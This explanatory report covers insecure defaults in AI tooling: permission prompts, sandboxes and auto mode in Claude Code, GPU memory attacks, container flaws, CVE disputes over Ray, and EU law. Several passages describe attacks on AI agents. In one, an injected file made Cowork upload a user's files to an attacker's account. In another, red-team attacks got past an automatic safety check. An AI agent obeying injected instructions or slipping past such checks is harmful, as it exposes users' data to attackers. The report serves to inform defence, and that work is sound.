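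The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, though testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own computers or projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check works. Even so, ordinary users are very unlikely to catch anything near 89 percent.

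A sandbox limits what a program can reach, so a person doesn't have to judge every command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced one for Claude Code. The operating system lets commands change files only inside the project folder, and they can connect only to approved addresses. If a command needs more, the user can grant an exception. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use, but this figure doesn't measure whether it prevented attacks. The sandbox was also off by default at launch, and users had to type `/sandbox` to turn it on.

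Anthropic says that a sandbox must restrict both file access and network access. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

A sandbox can still leak data through an address it allows. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic describes an attack in which a malicious file gave the agent hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to that account, and the sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its allowlist. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only the session's own token.

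Claude Code also had bugs that bypassed its consent prompt. It read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a command hidden in those settings could run before the user answered. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read the settings only after the user agrees.

Permission prompts are an especially poor protection for people who can't judge whether a command is safe. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The code can reach only the folders that the user shares, which can be read-only, and the user's main credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

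### Do people switch strict defaults off?

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, even though the flag that turns them off is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the original default, users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent kept stopping for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance", since users have to configure each new capability.

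This is a good argument against defaults that block ordinary work, but a weaker one against strict defaults in general. OpenClaw's messaging profile removed the main thing people wanted from the program. A coding agent, however, can do much of its work without contacting unknown addresses or changing files outside the project, so most users would lose little if those were off by default. Claude Code's sandbox set stricter limits and also interrupted people less.

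In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. This may well stop more harmful actions than asking a person every time, though it looks less strict. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and people catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in the rest, prompts stop about 10 percent of dangerous commands overall. Auto mode would stop about 44 percent even if half of users turned it off and had no protection. These figures are rough because they assume that real users behave like the paid testers.

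Auto mode also limits how much users can accidentally override it. Many had written rules that let any Python command run without approval, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the automatic check with attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 7 percent of them, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review risky changes to live systems themselves. Its documentation explains that users can also run the sandbox and auto mode together, so that a dangerous command that gets past the check still can't reach most of the computer or an unapproved address.

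## What protections can AI hardware switch on by default?

AI hardware can correct errors in its memory, erase one user's data before the next user's program starts, and encrypt traffic between the main processor and the GPU. The software that comes with it can also isolate containers from each other. Some recent GPUs correct memory errors by default, but cloud providers have rented out older cards with error correction off. AMD's memory clearing and Nvidia's confidential computing are off by default. Error correction makes the strongest published attack on GPU memory much slower but doesn't stop it.

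### What tenants share on a GPU

A cloud provider can rent one GPU to several customers, or tenants, at the same time. With time-slicing, the tenants' programs take turns running, and one tenant's data can stay in the GPU's memory while another's program runs. The tenants also share the driver, which controls what memory each program can use, and often the software that connects their containers to the GPU. A flaw in the GPU, the driver or this software can let one tenant read or change another's data. GPU software and hardware account for about half of the AI-related CVEs in Trend Micro's count.

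The GPU driver runs with full rights over the host computer, so an attack that starts on the GPU can give the attacker control of the whole machine. Even a workstation with a single owner is therefore at risk if it runs a stranger's GPU program.

### Error-correcting memory

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. If a program activates one row often enough, charge leaks from neighbouring rows until a bit there flips. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to access. Memory chips are designed to detect the hammering and refresh the threatened rows, but attackers can overwhelm this defence by hammering decoy rows too.

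In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. They hammered four sections of its memory for 30 hours each and flipped eight bits. They found no flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and RTX 3080. The researchers then arranged for a victim's image-recognition model to be stored in the vulnerable memory, and tried four of the flips on five different models.

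Two of the flips hit the top bit of the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. In the models' 16-bit format, changing this bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. One such flip cut the models' average accuracy from 71.26 percent to 0.08 percent, no better than random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit less important bits and barely changed accuracy.

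These were the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were usually enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. The attack also required the attacker and victim to share the card through time-slicing, and the victim's software to reuse freed memory immediately.

The attack also required error correction to be off, which was the default on the A6000. When it is on, the card uses one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data to find and repair a flipped bit, which takes up about 6 percent of the memory. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. Nvidia's July 2025 notice cited the researchers' finding that error correction "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in Khandelwal, 2026, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*).

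In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. With error correction off, the researchers used bit flips to alter the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program can use. They stole cryptographic keys from another program and took control of the host computer.

GPUBreach was one of three such attacks that researchers published in spring 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, most of the 25 tested cards with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000, were vulnerable. Error correction stopped all three attacks, but some of these cards don't offer it.

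### The attack that got past error correction

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a stronger attack. Earlier attacks hammered the decoy rows as hard as the rows next to the victim. The new attack focuses on the rows next to the victim and hits them up to 6.6 times as often. On the A6000, it caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16-byte block, which is more than the card can repair.

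| Flipped bits in a block | What error correction does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repairs the bit | Programs continue normally |
| 2 | Detects the error but can't repair it | The GPU stops all programs after about 10 milliseconds and needs a reset |
| 3 | Can mistake the error for a single flip and change a fourth bit | Programs continue with wrong data |

With error correction on, the researchers caused 94 double errors and one triple error in four sections of the A6000's memory. An attacker could crash the card about once an hour. Within 18 hours, the card had flagged itself as faulty, which made it eligible for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy.

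The researchers also took over the host computer. Twenty-six of the double errors could be used for this, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a double error, and the final steps of the attack take less than 1 millisecond. This method worked only if the computer's IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, was off, as it often is by default under Ubuntu Linux. The single triple error worked even with the IOMMU on.

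Error correction still slows the attack considerably. On the A6000, the complete attack took 1.1 minutes with error correction off. With it on, the researchers needed about four days to find usable errors and then less than two minutes to exploit them. A provider that monitors its cards might notice the rise in corrected errors during those days, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

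The A6000 is the only card on which the researchers demonstrated the takeover with error correction on. They had rented the other three cards in the study from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn error correction on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reports that the takeover worked with error correction on for all four.

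Nvidia now advises owners to turn on both error correction and the IOMMU rather than rely on error correction alone, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research. A driver update can't fully fix the problem. The attack also has no CVE identifier, so people who search for vulnerabilities by CVE will miss it.

Newer hardware looks safer so far. GPUThor caused no bit flips on any of the newer GDDR6 cards tested, or on a server card with a different type of memory. Several recent GPUs, including the H100 and RTX 5090, correct errors inside the memory chips by default. This correction could still fail if an attacker flipped several bits in one block.

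### Clearing memory between users

Rowhammer changes a victim's data, but other attacks only read it. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm failed to clear local memory, a small, fast area where programs keep the numbers they are working on. The next program to run could read whatever the previous one had left there. The attack needed fewer than ten lines of GPU code and no special permissions.

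The researchers used the flaw to read another user's conversation with a language model. Their program first collected enough leftover weights to identify the public model the victim was running, which they could then download. It then watched for the input to the model's last layer, only about 4 kilobytes of numbers, and repeated the final calculation to recover each word. The stolen text had a few wrong or missing words but was easy to follow.

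On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 181 megabytes leaked for each question the user asked. The demonstration was somewhat easier than a real attack, because the researchers replaced part of the victim's software with a more efficient version that kept the whole input in local memory. Nvidia and Arm said their GPUs were unaffected. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on Nvidia GPUs, which may be why Nvidia had already dealt with the problem.

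Apple responded by including fixes in its A17 and M3 processors, so people who buy devices with those chips don't have to do anything. Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices. AMD began releasing a new operating mode in May 2024. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the mode stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears leftover data between them, but it "is not enabled by default", and an administrator has to turn it on.

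AMD expects the ban on running programs together to reduce speed more than the clearing itself does. Someone who uses a graphics card alone would therefore lose little speed by turning the mode on, but would also gain little protection unless they ran untrusted programs. A cloud provider with many tenants on each card has the most to protect and would lose the most speed. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes a second leak, for which AMD offers the same optional mode as the remedy.

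The fixes were slow to reach users. In July 2025, AMD still planned to release the Windows update for some of its older cards that October. Six months after the disclosure, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) listed the fix as deferred in all seven versions shown. Linux developers have worked on clearing memory automatically. Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* describes a small program that wipes the GPU after each workload, but the proposed change turned it on for only one chip design.

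### Isolation in Nvidia's container toolkit

Containers can't use a GPU without help from the host. Nvidia's Container Toolkit provides that help by giving each container access to the driver's files and devices. The toolkit runs with administrator rights during this setup, even though it handles files and settings from the container image, which a stranger may have written.

Two serious flaws came from this arrangement, both with a severity score of 9.0. Nvidia fixed the first, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. The toolkit checked a file's location before using it, and between those two steps a malicious image could redirect the location to gain access to the host's files. According to Nvidia's bulletin, the flaw affected the default configuration in version 1.16.1 and earlier. It didn't affect the Container Device Interface (CDI), another way of connecting containers to GPUs.

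The first fix was incomplete, and Nvidia had to issue another in early 2025. Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit also stopped making certain Nvidia libraries from the container image available by default, so administrators now had to enable this themselves.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, became public in July 2025. While preparing a container, the toolkit ran a helper program with administrator rights, and this program accepted settings from the image. One of these settings makes Linux load a chosen library before any others, so an attacker could use it to run a malicious library on the host. Wiz showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw with a three-line recipe for building a container.

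The 2025 flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, but versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only when using CDI. Operators who had chosen CDI therefore avoided the 2024 flaw but were exposed to this one. Those who kept the older default were exposed to the 2025 flaw only from version 1.17.5 onward. Both flaws were bugs, so no choice of setting would have been reliably safe. A provider can limit the damage from such bugs by giving each tenant a separate virtual machine, so that someone who breaks out of a container still can't reach other tenants.

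### Confidential computing

The protections above depend on the cloud provider being honest. Confidential computing, which Nvidia first offered on the H100, is meant to protect a customer's data even from the provider. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on the main processor, and that machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. On the H100, the data in the GPU's memory isn't encrypted, but the hardware blocks outside access to it.

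The slowdown from confidential computing depends on how much data has to move. Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical language model queries on Nvidia's H100-generation GPUs. The slowdown was close to zero for the largest models, because most of their running time is spent on calculations inside the GPU. Programs that constantly move data between the processor and the GPU will probably slow down more.

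Confidential computing also assigns each whole GPU to one customer. Lin and colleagues point out that this would block GPUHammer's attack on other tenants, though they didn't test it. It also means the provider can't save money by sharing the GPU between customers.

Customers can request an attestation from the hardware, which is a signed statement of what equipment and software is running. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that these statements can be false, using an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. They could then use those keys to convince a customer that a program was running on a protected Nvidia GPU when it wasn't.

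TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest provider or employee could have but an ordinary tenant wouldn't. Chip makers generally say that their protections don't cover such physical attacks, although customers who distrust their provider may well worry about them.

Confidential computing is usually opt-in because it needs a suitable processor, GPU and virtual machine, and cloud companies sell it as a separate type of server. Even if a provider made it the default, customers would still have to check the attestation before sending any secrets, because otherwise they would have no evidence that the protection was on.

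### Who chooses, and for how long?

A person who rents a GPU may have no control over its protections, whereas anyone who installs PyTorch can change how it loads files. The GPUThor researchers couldn't turn on error correction for the cards they rented, but Amazon's and Google's cloud services let customers turn it off. When tenants share a card, one setting applies to all of them, so a tenant who wants protection depends on whoever controls the card.

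A bad choice can also last much longer in hardware than in software. Ray's users can get a safer default by installing a new version, but nobody can update the defences built into a memory chip. The GPUThor researchers recommend stronger error correction or better detection of hammering, and The Next Web reports that a complete fix will require new hardware. Owners may keep the old cards for years. Good choices last too, so a buyer of a chip that clears its memory automatically is protected without finding a setting or installing an update.

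The published attacks on GPU memory come from researchers. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported in July 2025 that nobody was exploiting the flaw. This could change, since the GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026. The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that nobody has stolen leftover data from GPU memory, because Trail of Bits found very few ways to detect such theft. But criminals currently have easier options, such as finding an open Ray server and running programs on its GPUs.

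## Why do maintainers keep unsafe defaults, and what makes them change?

Maintainers keep unsafe defaults mainly because a safer default breaks some users' programs and brings immediate complaints, while the attacks it would prevent hurt other people and may never happen. Public attacks and researchers' reports have done the most to change maintainers' minds. Law has had little effect so far, as the European Union's requirement to ship secure defaults doesn't apply until December 2027, and it won't cover most free Python libraries.

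### The case for leaving a default alone

A stricter default is certain to break some honest users' work, and nobody can say in advance how many attacks it will stop. Suppose a library has a million users and one in a hundred loses an hour to the change, for a total of 10,000 hours. If the victim of a successful attack loses 1,000 hours, the new default has to prevent ten attacks to make up for that time. Breakage can even make people less secure, because a team whose model no longer loads may stay on the old version and miss the fixes for other flaws.

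Maintainers keep unsafe defaults partly because safer ones can drive away new users. Someone trying out a free tool may give it only ten minutes, and may switch to a rival that starts straight away if they see an error about a missing token. When OpenClaw's developers turned off file and command tools by default, users complained that the agent could only chat. A project that loses users also loses some of the people who would have found and fixed its bugs.

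Some tools are also built to do something dangerous. Ray runs the code people submit, and Saglam writes, "That is what Ray is for." If the owner keeps the cluster on a closed network, as Anyscale expects, an authentication token adds a secret to distribute and another way for jobs to fail. It also does little against an intruder who already controls a machine in the cluster and can read the token there.

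Finally, experts need capabilities that safer defaults restrict. Researchers invent new kinds of layer, save unusual objects and leave agents running unattended, and a restriction designed for beginners can block the work they installed the tool to do. When that happens, they complain to maintainers, who are often unpaid.

### The case against

The experts' argument justifies an override but not an unsafe default, because an expert who needs the dangerous behaviour can turn it on with one line. An unsafe default leaves beginners exposed to a danger they have never heard of. It makes more sense for the maintainers, who know what their software does, to decide once for everybody than to leave the decision to millions of people who mostly don't know there is one.

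Breakage also happens mostly once, when the default changes, while attacks continue. In the example above, a default that prevents two attacks a year makes up for the breakage after five years.

The people harmed by an unsafe default often had no say in it. Users of the Flair library load pickle files without protection because Flair's maintainers chose that default. When attackers copy a company's database through an open server, the customers in that database have probably never heard of the software. Neither the maintainers nor the careless server owner bears all of the harm, so both will tend to take more risk than they should.

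The trusted-network argument was sound for the laboratories and data centres where many of these tools began. It fails when people run the same tools in containers on rented machines, as many have. Saglam now calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other", which is hard to reconcile with leaving authentication off.

The remaining serious objections are that a safer default can break existing work and discourage newcomers. These are good reasons to change a default slowly and to make the safe option easy to use, as Jupyter did with its automatic token, but much weaker reasons never to change it.

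### Who decides whether an unsafe default is a vulnerability?

The CVE Program authorises software makers, open-source projects and security firms to issue CVE identifiers. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the body with the most suitable remit, often the product's own maker, the first chance to decide whether to issue one. If the problem is already public and that body refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme has to decide. Anyone can dispute the result.

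The programme's definition of a vulnerability includes anything that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy", so whether a behaviour counts can depend on what the product's maker intended. A stranger who runs a command violates the policy if it reserves commands for administrators, but not if it lets anyone who can reach the server run them.

Ray 2.52 offers token authentication but leaves it off by default. VulnCheck published CVE-2025-34351 about this on the day of the release, 26 November 2025. *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10. On 2 December, VulnCheck withdrew the entry at the request of MITRE, which helps run the CVE Program. According to NVD, the entry "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security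 model".

The notice now gives a second reason, a conflict with CVE-2023-48022, the older entry for Ray's open job interface. The two reasons are hard to reconcile. If letting strangers run jobs on Ray is not a vulnerability, the older entry should be removed too, but it remains in the catalogue, still marked as disputed. The older entry is also a poor substitute, because NVD lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, and a scanner that matches version numbers would not connect it with Ray 2.52.

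The rejection also went against the CVE Program's own advice. Its *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, which applied at the time, recommended treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but MITRE was free to decide otherwise.

### When the scanners stay silent

Companies use scanners to compare their installed software with lists of known vulnerabilities. NVD hides rejected entries from its search results by default, and a scanner that relies on the CVE catalogue normally skips them. A security team can therefore run a Ray cluster that accepts commands from anyone who can reach it and still get a clean report.

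Some scanners still reported the problem because GitHub kept its own advisory. OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) reproduces that advisory, which is rated critical. The advisory covers versions only up to 2.52.0, but the default stayed the same through version 2.58. Someone who upgraded from 2.52 to 2.53 would have seen the warning disappear even though authentication was still off by default.

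There are reasonable arguments for leaving unsafe defaults out of the CVE catalogue. In the CVE Program's public discussion of the rule, participants objected that "insecure" is subjective and that its meaning changes over time. They also worried that makers would choose worse designs to avoid a CVE. A CVE is most useful when there is an update to install, but in November 2025 no version of Ray had authentication on by default. Giving every questionable design choice an entry would also add to the alerts that security teams already ignore.

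But deferring to the maker's security model lets the maker excuse almost any default by documenting it, even in places where few users will look.

Participants in the discussion repeatedly said that a better test was whether the default's behaviour is surprising. New rules, in force since 25 August 2026, partly adopt this test. They still recommend treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially when the behaviour is unexpected or lets an attacker in directly, but they allow an issuing body to exempt a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. An earlier draft would have recommended the exemption.

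Under these rules, Ray's old default could be judged either to qualify for a CVE or not. It let attackers in directly, and Anyscale had documented the need for a closed network for years. But it is doubtful that the default was widely known, since it surprised even the experts Oligo consulted. Under the rules, an issuing body that can't decide should lean towards issuing a CVE, which would favour one for Ray. The new rules don't apply to past decisions, though, so CVE-2025-34351 stays rejected.

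### What has moved maintainers

Public attacks seem to be the strongest pressure on maintainers to change unsafe defaults. The 2024 attacks on Ray may well have led Anyscale to start building token authentication. Anyscale announced it three days after Oligo's second report of attacks, too soon for that report to have prompted the work. CISA's listing of a Ray flaw as exploited in August 2026 may have hurried a change that Ray's developers had already planned. They began turning tokens on by default soon after the listing, but VulnCheck's advisory shows that they had planned to do so nine months before.

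Maintainers change unsafe defaults fastest when they accept a researcher's report that there is a flaw. Keras's developers made safe mode work on old files after an outside report, and LangChain's tightened several defaults while fixing a bug. Meta replaced pickle in Llama Stack within the year. Anyscale regarded Ray's open job interface as a design decision, and nearly three years passed between the first reports and the first partial change of default. The argument over CVE status matters because a CVE puts a problem on both the maintainers' and their customers' lists of bugs.

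Large customers can push for safer defaults by refusing to buy insecure products, but they also resist them because they have the most old files and scripts that a change could break. Customer complaints led Microsoft to suspend its block on Office macros for a few weeks. A big company can also protect itself without getting the default changed. Red Hat, for example, isolated Ray clusters on its own platform while Ray's default stayed the same.

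### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the only current measure that makes secure defaults a general legal duty for software. It requires products to reach the market "with a secure by default configuration", as quoted in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. The duty depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and applies "where applicable". A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a product made to order.

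The Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. Rules on the bodies that check products took effect on 11 June 2026, according to DLA Piper, and manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The duty to ship secure defaults starts with the other main obligations on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, from July 2026, left that date unchanged. The non-binding guidance explains how the Commission interprets the Act, including its treatment of open source.

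The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers a free library only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Publishing open-source software without monetising it does not count as commercial, even if companies help pay for its development, and people who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the regulation. Free software can still count as commercial if its supplier charges for technical support at a profit or uses the software as a platform for selling other services.

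The second kind of business is common in AI, where many companies publish a free tool and sell a hosted or extended version. The Act also places lighter obligations on open-source stewards than on manufacturers. Stewards are organisations that give long-term support to a free project that others will use commercially. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts PyTorch, Ray and safetensors, looks like a steward, since the Act mentions foundations and counts hosting and governing a project as support. Fermigier (2026) points out in *Cyber Resilience Act* that stewards face no fines for breaching the Act.

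Fermigier also found that the Act's English and French versions differ on whether a manufacturer can also be a steward. In English, a steward is a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to rule out any company that sells a product of its own. The French text excludes only the manufacturer of the product in question. The July guidance is more permissive than either version. It lets one company be the manufacturer of a program's paid edition and the steward of its free edition, but the Commission can revise the guidance.

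The other measures have even less hold on a Python library.

| Measure | What it asks for | Legal force | Does it bind a free Python library? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | a secure default configuration | binding from 11 December 2027 | only if someone supplies it commercially |
| UK product security regime | no universal default passwords | binding since 29 April 2024 | no, it covers consumer devices |
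| UK code of practice for AI cyber security, and the ETSI standard based on it | security throughout an AI system's life | voluntary | no |
| CISA's Secure by Design pledge | progress on seven goals, including fewer default passwords | voluntary | no |

The British ban on shared default passwords requires each device to have its own password or let the user set one. LiteLLM's sample key is the same kind of mistake as a shared default password, but the ban covers consumer devices, and LiteLLM isn't one. The ban also applies to products that have passwords, so it would be poorly suited to servers that don't require one.

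The British government published its AI code of practice in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, then turned it into a standard. The standard is voluntary, but customers can give it some force by writing it into contracts. CISA's pledge depends on the agency's willingness to follow up with the firms that signed, which is less certain now that the campaign's leaders have left.

The European Act may affect a library's maintainers even where it doesn't bind them. A company that sells a product containing Ray will have to make the whole product secure by default. It can change the settings in its own copy of Ray, but if many companies have to make the same change, some may prefer to pay to have it made in Ray itself.

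The reporting duty may matter sooner. Manufacturers must give a first warning of a severe incident within 24 hours, and according to Fermigier this applies even if no one has identified a flaw. A manufacturer might avoid a CVE by calling a default intentional, but it will find it harder to avoid reporting a break-in that came through that default.

Few maintainers can be changing defaults because of the Act yet. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation that 66 percent of open-source practitioners were unaware of the deadline and unprepared for it. As of mid-September, the EU had not published the harmonised standards detailing how manufacturers should comply, so there is no official checklist for "secure by default" yet.

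### How to change a default with less breakage

Maintainers can spread the change over several releases, so that most users adapt before anything fails. PyTorch did roughly this with `torch.load`.

| Stage | Someone who changes nothing | What the maintainers do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | has no protection, but sees a message | explain the danger and build a safe mode |
| Opt-in | still has no protection | find out what the safe mode breaks, and repair what they can |
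| Opt-out | has protection, though some programs fail | help users make narrow exceptions |
| Removal | has protection and can't switch it off | offer a separate tool for old files |

A warning should appear only when the coming change would affect the user's program, and it should recommend the safe setting first. A badly worded warning can lead users to write the unsafe setting into thousands of scripts before the default changes, and those scripts will then override the new default.

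Maintainers should measure what a safer default would break while it is still opt-in. For a file loader, they can run the safe mode on popular public files, as Kellas and colleagues later did for PyTorch, and see which harmless ones fail. They should also announce the version in which the default will change. Otherwise, library authors have little reason to prepare, and the opt-in stage can last for years.

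When maintainers switch to a safer default, the error message should list the narrowest exception first, which PyTorch's doesn't. Maintainers can also start by applying the safer default to new installations, which have no old scripts to break, but existing installations can stay exposed for a long time, as MongoDB's did.

Removing an unsafe loader isn't always sensible, because some laboratories will need to open ten-year-old files and will keep an old, vulnerable version of the library if the new one can't read them. A separate converter, which people can run on an isolated machine, lets them convert the files without leaving the unsafe loader in everyone's installation.

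A CVE can help users who haven't upgraded, because scanners can alert people who still run the old versions. If a maker changes a default to fix a vulnerability, the CVE rules recommend that issuing bodies accept that the vulnerability existed, so maintainers who request a CVE when they make such a change will probably get one. Requesting it takes some courage, since it puts a critical flaw on the project's record for behaviour the maintainers had defended for years.

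How long maintainers should take to phase out an unsafe default depends on how actively attackers are exploiting it. Each extra month of warnings delays breaking some users' programs but leaves other users unprotected for longer. Two years may be reasonable for a file format that attackers seldom use, but it is far too long for a server that criminals are already scanning for. Requiring a password before that server will start will inconvenience its users for only a few hours.

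## Have safer defaults reduced attacks on AI systems?

The available figures don't show whether safer defaults have reduced attacks on AI systems. Attacks rose sharply during 2026, but so did the number of systems to attack, and most of the figures count attempts, flagged files or exploited flaws rather than victims. The few detailed accounts of break-ins suggest that a missing login helped attackers in some cases and that attackers got past a login in others.

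### What would count as a reduction?

A safer default works if attackers compromise fewer systems than they would have under the old one. That is different from compromising fewer than last year, because the number of systems and the attackers' efforts also change. A simple formula separates these influences:

incidents = N × [s × b + (1 − s) × p]

Here N is the number of deployments, and s is the share that run the safe default without an override. Each year, attackers compromise an unsafe deployment with probability p and a safe one with probability b. The probability b is above zero because attackers can bypass a protection or find another way into the same machine.

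As an invented example, suppose there are 100,000 deployments, p is 5 percent, and b is 0.5 percent. If 60 percent of owners upgrade and a fifth of those override the new default, s is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48.

| Situation | Calculation | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe default everywhere | 100,000 × 5% | 5,000 |
| Safer default, s = 0.48 | 100,000 × (0.48 × 0.5% + 0.52 × 5%) | 2,840 |
| The same, with twice as many deployments | 200,000 × (0.48 × 0.5% + 0.52 × 5%) | 5,680 |

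The new default cuts incidents by 43 percent, but if the number of deployments then doubles, there are more incidents than at the start. The proportional fall is s × (1 − b/p), which doesn't depend on N. A study therefore has to measure the rate of compromise per deployment rather than the total number of incidents.

Attackers can also become more active. In the example, incidents return to 5,000 if p rises from 5 to about 9.2 percent while b stays the same. If p rose because AI made attacks cheaper, the default would still be preventing about 4,200 incidents, since there would be about 9,200 without it. If p rose because attackers turned from the protected systems to those still open, the default would have moved the harm to other people without reducing it.

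The formula also treats all unsafe deployments alike, although a server with a public address is in much more danger than a laptop. Suppose a fifth of deployments account for four fifths of the compromises. A default that protected only the other deployments would prevent at most a fifth of the compromises, but the formula, with s at 0.8, would give a fall of 72 percent. It may overestimate the effect of Ray 2.59 in this way, because that version mainly protects laptops.

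### Exploited flaws in AI tools

More AI tools have appeared in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In May 2025, CISA listed a flaw in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications, and gave federal agencies until 26 May to fix it, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. CISA added at least seven flaws in AI tools in 2026. The security company Expel dates another Langflow entry to March, and Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* dates one for LiteLLM to June. Flaws in Ray and MLflow were added in August. In September, CISA added another LiteLLM flaw and one in Kestra, which runs automated workflows, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). November's additions included a flaw in GPUStack, a tool for running models on groups of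 GPUs, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026).

Some of these entries result from missing logins. Expel attributes three of the six Langflow flaws it describes to gaps in authentication. The login is very important in Langflow because, according to researchers Paganini quotes, every regular user can run code on the server by design.

But the catalogue can't show whether a default has worked, because CISA lists a flaw once, whether attackers used it against one machine or ten thousand. If Ray's tokens cut the number of victims by 90%, Ray's entry would not change.

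Most published flaws in AI tools have not been used in any known attack. Expel tracked more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs from 50 vendors and reported evidence of exploitation for 4.2 percent. The share that attackers have used is probably lower, because Expel counts published demonstration code and scores that predict future attacks as evidence.

The figure may also partly reflect how Expel selected its examples. Expel set out to describe the top three CVEs for nine of the ten tools it profiles, and each of those nine has exactly three CVEs with such evidence. Together, the ten tools have such evidence for 33 of their 770 CVEs, or 4.3 percent, which is suspiciously close to the overall figure.

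### Attacks on decoys

The security firm GreyNoise set up fake Ollama servers and logged 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* calls these sessions attacks in its headline but also describes the activity as reconnaissance. One scanner can open many sessions without breaking into anything, and even an attack on a fake server may harm no one. The figure counts detections on the fake servers, so it would have been much the same if every real Ollama server had required a password.

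Wiz's decoys provide better evidence about defaults, because Wiz published what the attackers tried to do. For 90 days, it ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other AI services. Some LiteLLM decoys used the published sample key `sk-1234`, and attackers used that key to ask the model behind the gateway for its name. The answer would help them decide whether to steal the provider's key, run their own requests at the owner's expense, or move on. A random key would have blocked these requests.

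A random key wouldn't have stopped every attacker, because Wiz also saw some exploit a LiteLLM flaw that made it accept invalid tokens, sometimes just the letter "x". *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that this flaw was exploitable on hundreds of public gateways. Wiz had found about 300 gateways that accepted the sample key or required no login, so the flaw may have exposed about as many owners as those settings did.

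Other attackers abused a LiteLLM feature that tests a new tool server by running a command. They supplied a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then replied as a real tool server would, so the test appeared to succeed.

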